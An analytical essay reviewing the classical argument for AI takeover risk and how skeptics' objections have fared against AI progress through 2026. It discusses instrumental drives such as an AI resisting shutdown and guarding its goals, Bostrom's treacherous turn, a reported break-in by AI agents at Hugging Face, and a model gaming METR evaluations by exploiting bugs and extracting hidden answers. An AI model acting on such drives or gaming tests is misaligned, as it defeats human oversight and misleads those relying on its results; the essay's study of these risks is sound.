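# Early Objections to AI Risk That Outlasted Rapid Progress in AI

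## The argument the skeptics were answering

In this debate, AI risk means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control and does lasting harm to humanity, including extinction. The classical argument for taking that possibility seriously developed between 1965 and 2014. In outline, machines reach human-level ability, improve themselves, become superintelligent (better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work), gain decisive power, and pursue goals that conflict with ours.

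Some critics replied that machines could never reach such ability, or that the day was too distant to matter yet. Progress in AI has since undercut many of these claims. Other critics supposed that very capable machines would arrive but doubted the predicted consequences. Some argued that new technology needs slow experiments or that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, others that the machines would depend on human workers and factories or would have no coherent goals of their own. People still raise these objections in late 2026. The objections may have lasted because they are right, or because nothing has tested them yet. To tell which, one has to know exactly what the critics were objecting to.

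### From human level to superintelligence

The oldest piece of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

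Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later literature is about this condition, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes in *Should we be afraid of AI?*

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would go. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper from a California research group then called the Singularity Institute, described two opposing pressures. Every improvement makes the AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest improvements come first, so each new one is harder to find. They expected the first effect to be stronger. They thought powerful AI was limited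 more by software than by hardware, so by the time someone wrote the program, there might be enough spare computers to run many fast copies. They also saw no reason for progress to stall at the human level, since humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilization, and possibly the least intelligent species that could.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this into something closer to a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the charity evaluator GiveWell, in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, called the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, reports it, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to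 improve):

dI/dt = O / R

While human engineers do the work, O depends on their number and skill. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so O rises as the system gets smarter. Suppose, for simplicity, that O is proportional to I. The speed of growth then depends on how R changes. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. If R rises faster than I, growth slows down even though the system doing the research keeps getting smarter.

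Bostrom wrote that a slow "takeoff" (the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence) "cannot be excluded", but argued that people should take a moderate or fast one seriously. He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days.

### From superintelligence to power

A very intelligent machine might still have no power over the world, so the argument needs to explain how intelligence would lead to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute, gave the best-known explanation in a chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, or of a poor professor with a high IQ, when they should think of the difference between humans and mice. On his scale from amoeba to human, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein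 is a small dot. He pointed out that persuasion, leadership and strategy also happen in the brain, and that no chimpanzees are chief executives. He wrote that people who call intelligence no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees", when human intelligence produced them. Early humans had little in the way of claws, armour or venom, and an observer at the time could not have guessed that their descendants would drive tanks.

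Yudkowsky also argued that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain is physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's worth of thinking in 31 seconds. To illustrate what it could do, he described a fast AI that works out how to design proteins, sends orders by courier to existing laboratories, and has the beginnings of its own molecular machinery in about a week, which at that speed is nearly twenty thousand years of thinking time. He acknowledged that he had made the scenario up, and said that something smarter would probably find a better route.

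Bostrom's version concerned competition between AI projects. If one pulled far enough ahead of the others, it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. If those goals were the machine's and humanity had not agreed to them, this would be a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

### Why the goals would conflict with ours

Yudkowsky himself warned against assuming that an AI would overwhelm us just because it could, since it would also need a motive. He called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after an imaginary futurist who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them.

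Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that a dangerous motive would arise almost by itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot built to play chess, which he discussed at length in a lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Better software would help it win more of its future games, so it has a reason to improve itself. If someone rewrote its goal, its future self would stop caring about chess, so it has a reason to guard the goal. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for nearly any purpose, so it has a reason to acquire them, with no built-in concern for whoever has them now. He expected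 the robot to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Two features of this reasoning matter for the later criticism. First, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal. His definition therefore assumed goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about particular outcomes. Second, he used a theorem in economics to argue that self-improving systems would move towards coherence, meaning choices consistent enough for one stable set of goals to account for them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might deter rivals by visibly giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off. But he thought the basic logic was plain. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble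 with it, while members of his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom stated the argument as two theses, which Goertzel (2015) quotes in full in *Superintelligence*, a long critical essay on Bostrom's book. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists these as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

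Together, the theses imply that an AI would not need to hate people to kill them. People need energy and materials to live, and a powerful system might take those resources for some other use. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes an AI harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's much-repeated line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

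Bostrom worked through ways designers might try to give the machine a nice goal and found that short instructions tend to go wrong. A superintelligence told to make people smile could satisfy the instruction by paralysing their facial muscles into a permanent grin. Good behaviour in testing would also prove little, because a weak AI with bad goals has every reason to cooperate until it is strong enough not to. Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn.

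### Where each objection lands

When the economist Bryan Caplan disputed this argument, Yudkowsky gave him a list of its premises and asked which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) replied point by point and immediately granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". This is a good question to ask any critic of the argument, because the premises are separate and hardly any critics reject them all.

The engineer Alan Winfield made the chain itself the target. In a 2014 article that Michael Shermer quotes approvingly in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Winfield strung the steps together as a row of ifs, ending with "if we fail to pull the plug", and judged the outcome improbable though not impossible. The arithmetic behind this is easy to check. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step, times the probability of each later step given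 those before it. Five steps at 90 per cent each leave 59 per cent. Five at 50 per cent leave about 3. A critic can therefore change the conclusion a good deal without breaking anything, by making one step doubtful. (The sum covers only one route, though. If AI could take over without an intelligence explosion, the probability of that has to go on top.)

Some skeptics rejected the premise that machines will reach the human level, calling it impossible or too remote to worry about. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to relax, arguing that people misunderstood how far off machines with their own intentions were.

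Other critics questioned how fast AI could improve itself. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, using many separate modules. He saw no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate this at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*; "foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which bears on how much extra effort from an AI would achieve. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, suspected that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that humans may face the same wall, so he doubted how high intelligence can go as much as how quickly it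 can get there.

Bottleneck objections target the step from intelligence to power. They claim that something other than intelligence limits how fast or how far a capable AI can change the world. Kevin Kelly's essay "Thinkism" identifies experiments as the limit, while others point to human labour and industry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his review of Bostrom's book, questioned the returns to intelligence, that is, how much more a system achieves when its intelligence rises and its other resources stay the same. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of a recent book restating the argument for AI risk, treats how long advanced technology would take to invent and mature as a separate question from whether it is possible. Eric Schmidt of Google had a more practical doubt. He thought people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

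The remaining objections concerned the goals an AI would have. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Goertzel, who builds AI systems and accepted most of the earlier steps, objected that Bostrom had described what is possible for minds in general, while the minds people build and teach will not be a random sample of possible minds. He also thought the danger came from building AI as a reward maximizer, not from AI in general.

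### What surviving amounts to

An objection survives if nobody has refuted it, and surviving objections fall into three grades: *tested and upheld*, *weakened but standing*, and *not yet tested*. The claim that laboratory work will hold back even the cleverest machine could earn any of them. It would be tested and upheld if very capable AI systems had free use of well-equipped laboratories for years and discovery still went at its old pace, because the claim could have failed under those conditions and didn't. It would be weakened but standing if automation made many experiments much faster while others took as long as ever, because the evidence would have narrowed the claim but what remained would still matter if true. It would be not yet tested if nobody had given a sufficiently capable system the chance to do such work, however long ago the objection was published. An objection can earn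 different grades for different premises.

The last of these grades explains how a false objection can survive a great deal of progress. Any better machine might refute the claim that "No machine will do this within twenty years." But "Even a superintelligence would need decades of experiments" is a conditional claim, so no observation can directly contradict it until a superintelligence exists. Weaker systems can provide only indirect evidence.

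Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much an objection's survival should raise confidence in it. The rule multiplies the odds that the objection is true by the chance that it would have survived if true, divided by the chance that it would have survived if false. If a false objection had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the past decade because nobody could check it, then survival multiplies the odds by at most about 1.05, which barely changes them. If a false objection had only a 20 per cent chance, survival can multiply the odds by as much as 5.

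Vague wording protects a claim in much the same way. Goertzel complained that Bostrom's "wide range" of goals might mean 10 per cent of them or a hundredth of 1 per cent, and a critic's claim that intelligence has "limits" is equally vague. The same criticism applies to the classical argument, since its steps about superintelligence are conditionals too.

The objections also differ in what they would establish if they were right. Some support the conclusion that there will be *no takeover*, because a system that isn't trying to bring anything about has no use for control of the world. Others support only *a slower takeover*. If every new technology takes years of trial and error, Yudkowsky's one-week scenario with the couriers could not happen, but a patient system might still take over in thirty years, which would give people longer to notice and respond. Still others support *a takeover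 that needs human help*. Machines that rely on miners, electricians and chip factories would need the people who do that work, but could still pay, deceive or threaten them. This dependence is therefore more directly a reason to expect humans to stay alive than to expect them to stay in charge.

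## Claims of impossibility and remoteness that progress undercut

Claims that human-level AI was impossible or remote make a useful comparison for the objections that lasted, because better machines can refute them directly. But many critics between 2011 and 2015 hedged or named dates that are still decades away, and in several cases progress has disproved a critic's reasons while leaving the prediction open.

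### Why people distrusted AI forecasts

Skeptics had good reason to doubt anyone who thought human-level AI was close. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recounts the forecasts of Herbert Simon, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967, which was 30 years too early. In 1965 he said machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do."

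With the board game Go, people made the opposite mistake. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that computers needed "maybe ten years" to beat top players without a head start. He added that he didn't like to make predictions. An even match against a top professional was all it would take to check him. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, introduced a program from Google DeepMind for the one game that had so far "thwarted A.I. research". Two months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Coulom was about eight years out. (Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had made much the same guess in 2007, and his was about right.)

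Coulom's forecast was wrong, but it concerned one game, and he offered it as a guess. Broader claims mattered more to the debate about AI risk.

### Great programmers and great mathematicians

In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, and an open letter followed. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that mainstream researchers expected human-level ability in 10 or 20 years, though not in every aspect of intelligence. He was much less sure that computers would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians", or do other creative work well. He said the obstacles "may actually be fundamental barriers". He thought people new to the field underestimated how fast problems grow in complexity, and so overestimated what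 extra computing power would achieve.

First-rate mathematics or programming by a machine would be evidence against his claim. The closest thing to a test of such mathematics is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 the technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

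Those two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

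PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Finding flaws is only one part of programming, but experts had already reviewed the same code.

Selman can fairly reply that he was talking about creativity. Current systems are much worse at seeing which problems are worth posing than at solving problems posed by somebody else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train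 models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is harder to do when success is vague or takes years to show than when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

If there is a fundamental barrier, it isn't where Selman suggested, at least for problems with checkable answers. His doubt about work that depends on judgment is weaker than it was in 2015 but still reasonable. He made no prediction that could fail, because he only called the matter unclear.

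### Whether science must understand the mind first

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave the most careful argument that superhuman AI was far off in "The Singularity Isn't Near", which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected that by 2045 superhuman machines would bring about a "singularity", after which nobody can predict the human future. Allen and Greaves thought it would be "a very long time coming". The web page *Existential risk from AI* quotes their central premise: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

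They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each step takes more effort than the last.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies the future of AI, lays the argument out in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

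- Scientists could work out in detail how the brain works. Allen thought this would take a massive acceleration in brain science, of which he saw no sign.
- Engineers could duplicate a brain. That wouldn't avoid the problem, because even a perfect scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
- Engineers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought AI research was far from doing so, and did not appear to be improving exponentially.

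In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil first complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his book, apparently without reading it. AI Impacts made the more useful criticism that slow progress and a long way to go don't together imply that researchers will miss a particular date, unless someone can say how slow the progress is and how far there is to go. The group wanted comparable measures of progress, which hardly existed.

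METR has since measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small next to a ninetyfold rise. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months.

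That is exponential improvement, and it comes from the approach Allen thought least promising. Developers trained very large neural networks on very large amounts of data without first having a deep theory of cognition, and they still only partly understand how these networks work.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind that chart. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model also cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests, more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also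 getting harder to measure. These problems make it hard to say exactly how good the latest models are, but they aren't evidence of the slow progress in Allen's argument.

Allen and Greaves's conclusion hasn't been disproved, since 2045 is 19 years away, but their reason for believing it no longer holds. A defender could still argue that today's methods will stall short of human level and that the rest of the way will require a science of cognition. That may be true, but it is a different argument from theirs and needs its own evidence.

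The complexity brake is harder to judge. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published version, so readers can't fully check this estimate. Even if it is right, the brake could still be real, because progress can speed up while each advance gets harder if companies put in much more effort each year. The study does count against Allen's expectation that the brake would slow progress overall, at least so far.

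### Brooks's cats and lizards

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, wrote a 2014 article on Robohub. It contains a timetable and a list of things that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) does not help a machine do, and the two have fared very differently.

In 2014, Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Even in 2044 it will be hard to say whether he was right, because he gave no test for how much intentionality a lizard has. The longer forecast can't be confirmed for centuries, though it would fail as soon as a malevolent AI appeared.

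Brooks argued partly that hard engineering takes a long time. People had flown winged aircraft for over a hundred years before researchers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else and both groups tended to predict it 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That seems fair, but it applies equally to his own estimate of "most likely, centuries".

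Brooks wrote that deep learning could sort pictures into cats and non-cats but was little help in knowing "what catness is", or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He also wrote that it didn't help a machine explain how it knew something, what followed from it, or what would be the case if it were false. Current chatbots are evidence against these claims, because they are deep learning systems that can compare cats with salamanders and reason about what would follow if cats laid eggs. They can also explain how they reached an answer, but the explanation may be wrong, so his point about explanation still partly holds.

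Most of the list has failed outright as a claim about performance. Brooks put "know" in quotation marks, and he might say that fluent answers aren't knowledge. But if no answer could show knowledge, his claim doesn't limit what the machine can do, so it gives people no reason to relax.

He also dismissed the idea of connecting a robot like the Roomba to a system with broad knowledge of the world, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson. He wrote that the technical difficulties were enormous and that "No one is really trying". People are now trying, and Google DeepMind has put its Gemini Robotics system to work sorting parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Two of his conditions for a dangerous machine are still in dispute, however. He thought it would need hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and an intention to do harm. Being able to talk about everyday things such as cats does not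 give a machine either one.

### From "hopeless" to "not this way"

Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, quotes Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, as saying that the field was "a long way away from building anything that could be a concern" to the public. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's safety research grew faster after its response to the incident. George was wrong unless eleven years counts as "a long way", which he could still argue because he gave no timeframe.

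The same article paraphrases Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, as describing human-level AI as a difficult goal, if not a hopeless one. His present position is narrower. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That month Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the same approach, disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human-level ability in every area. Both positions are consistent with every benchmark score above. A system built mainly on a language model that matched people at nearly all cognitive work would count against LeCun's position, but nobody has shown one.

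The best evidence for their view comes from ordinary work, where models do much worse than on tests. OpenAI measured how often its agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more often than not on both groups of tasks, months after METR had estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

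In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do, because test designers choose tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He also finds that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening. Results on GDPx, a set of long, realistic assignments in 11 fields from chip design to law, also support this view. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 per cent and that every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the test, said that safety filters had lowered some of the leading scores.

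Naam makes a strong case that a 16-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do two days of anyone's job. The case that this ability is far off is weaker, because OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and low scores on new tests, such as FrontierMath, have been poor guides to scores a year later.

Experts still forecast fairly long timelines to AGI. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the skilled forecasters. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating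 progress.

A date of 2050 gives little support to the skeptics of 2014, because it is about a quarter of a century away and Brooks was talking about centuries. The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires a system to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A system could be useless at law and still be better than almost anyone at breaking into computers, so the forecast isn't an estimate of when AI might first become dangerous.

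## Experiments that thinking cannot replace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, disputed how much would change once a machine smarter than people existed. He made the argument in *Thinkism*, published on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008, and it doesn't depend on how soon such machines arrive or how clever they become. He granted that nothing in the universe or in our minds seems to rule out a machine as smart as a person, and that a smarter one was probably possible too. He thought it might well appear by 2045, and he bet that it would come from Google.

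### Kelly's argument

Kelly quoted a scenario from people who expected a sudden singularity. In it, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, then solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more hours. (Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do, so solving this problem would help a designer make proteins to order.) The AI emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines. This is close to Yudkowsky's one-week scenario.

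Kelly's own forecast for the day after such an AI appeared was "not much". His reasoning has four premises:

1. Hard problems need data that nobody has. No intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and contemplating it.
2. The missing data come from experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
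3. Many experiments take calendar time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so results from living things take days, months or years to arrive.
4. Simulation doesn't remove the delay. A simulated cell can run very fast, but someone has to check it against a real cell, which can't.

He concluded that there would be no instant discoveries "the minute, hour, day or year" after the AI arrived. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that clever enough thinking can solve a problem by itself.

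This conclusion is modest, and Kelly hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly. But he opened the essay by telling readers not to worry about the singularity in their lifetimes, and closed it by telling them to relax. His premises don't justify that reassurance. If the first great inventions took ten years to arrive, most of his readers would still live to see them. The premises also don't apply to a takeover that needs no new science. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, didn't have to wait for slow biological experiments. At most, the objection supports the conclusion that a takeover would be slower if it required new physical technology.

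How much slower depends on how much of the answer is already in the data people have and how many rounds of experiment it would take to get the rest, neither of which Kelly estimated.

### How much the existing data contain

Yudkowsky had attacked the first premise a few months before Kelly wrote it down. His short story *That Alien Message*, from May 2008, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. The stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit per second. After a month and a half people have 4,194,304 bits, roughly one frame of a film. The next frame comes ten years later. With a decade to think about each frame, people infer the physics of the universe that the frames depict. They eventually conclude that they live in a simulation, and that the aliens who run it are not very bright. They work out the aliens' equivalent of protein folding and talk one alien into mixing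 some vials that arrive in the mail, which gives them their first machines in the aliens' world. All of this takes three days in the aliens' time.

The story rests on an argument about information. On average, one bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So in principle, *n* bits could single out one possibility among 2ⁿ, and four million bits would be far more than enough to choose between all the theories physicists have ever written down. Yudkowsky thought even Einstein came nowhere near this limit. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

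A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the claim about the apple. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video, the apples fall side by side at the same rate and don't move towards each other. To a viewer who knew nothing of the Earth, that would count as evidence against Newton's law that masses attract. More video hardly helps, because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal then revealed that the example pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without simulating Newton's or Einstein's gravity.

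On the apple, titotal has the better case. Yudkowsky himself said that bits count towards his limit only if they depend on the thing in question, and a webcam's bits barely depend on the attraction between apples. But Yudkowsky had claimed only that relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps not at the top. A real AI would also have everything scientists have published to start from, including Cavendish's result, and not just three frames of video. titotal agreed that an AI given the same experimental results could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did.

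People could certainly make some discoveries from data they already have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. *Think Twice* (2013), a point-by-point reply to Kelly, adds older cases, such as the hot-air balloon. The ancient Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make one, but the first recorded flight was in 1783.

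A better thinker could presumably have shortened those delays. But the examples can't show how much of cancer or ageing research resembles CRISPR, because nobody can list the discoveries that existing data are too poor to support. Kelly's first premise probably holds for some problems but not others.

### Faster experiments and fewer of them

*Think Twice* also disputes Kelly's point about calendar time. It proposes that an AI could run experiments faster, make them smaller, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Once experiments had confirmed part of a model, the AI could explore that part in simulation at millions of times real-world speed. The author still accepts that only physical experiments can verify a model, but disagrees with Kelly about how many an AI would need and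 how long they would take.

Parallel experiments support this argument less than they seem to. Studying a thousand mice for two years gives much better data than studying one, but it still takes two years. Scientists can run everything at once only if they know all their questions in advance, which they don't when each question depends on the last answer. Simulation is similarly limited, since it can replace an experiment only where the model is already trustworthy. Choosing better experiments, which is a kind of thinking, is the most promising of the four because it could reduce the number of rounds.

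A formula from computing makes the difference clear. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that can use them. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then by what people now call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An imaginary ten-year research programme consists of two years of thinking and eight years of experiments, with no overlap, so *p* is 0.2. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, *p/s* falls to zero and the speed-up is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The programme still takes eight years. If better choices also cut the rounds of experiment to a quarter, that saves six more years.

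| What the AI improves | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Speed of thought only | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Choice of experiments only | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Both | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 5 |

Kelly was right that a fast mind alone would achieve little in a programme like this one. But he treated the time experiments take as something thinking can't reduce, when much of it depends on how many experiments someone has to run. The figure of a quarter is invented, and no one knows the true one. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, but offers no evidence for the ratio.

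*Think Twice* comes closest to historical evidence with its example of the Second World War, when governments gave many scientists plenty of money and an urgent purpose. Its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. Even that may be too high, since two of its examples, radar and the jet engine, date from the 1930s.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei agrees with Kelly that the need for experiments slows progress, but he still expects enormous change. His essay assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the idea that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world in days, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many experiments must be done in sequence. He also lists missing data, chaotic systems that can't be predicted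 far ahead, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics as limits. But he finds it equally implausible that so much intelligence would add very little.

He estimates 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, or roughly ten times the normal rate. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, often in small projects that nobody expected much from, so he infers that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. He also thinks that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI scientists could pursue many at once.

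Amodei was open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one. These positions are compatible because running more programmes in parallel increases how much research finishes, but not how soon the first results can arrive. That depends on the rounds that have to happen in sequence, and Amodei believes some number of those is unavoidable. In the ten-year example above, a tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in one year, so experiments would have to shrink from eight years to one even if thinking took no time. He expects new methods, such as replacing tests on live animals with tests on cells, to provide some of that reduction.

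The inference about talent is the weak point, because the same people might keep making discoveries after early success brought them good laboratories, money and the best students. Amodei trained as a biologist and calls his figures guesses, but he also runs a company that sells AI to scientists.

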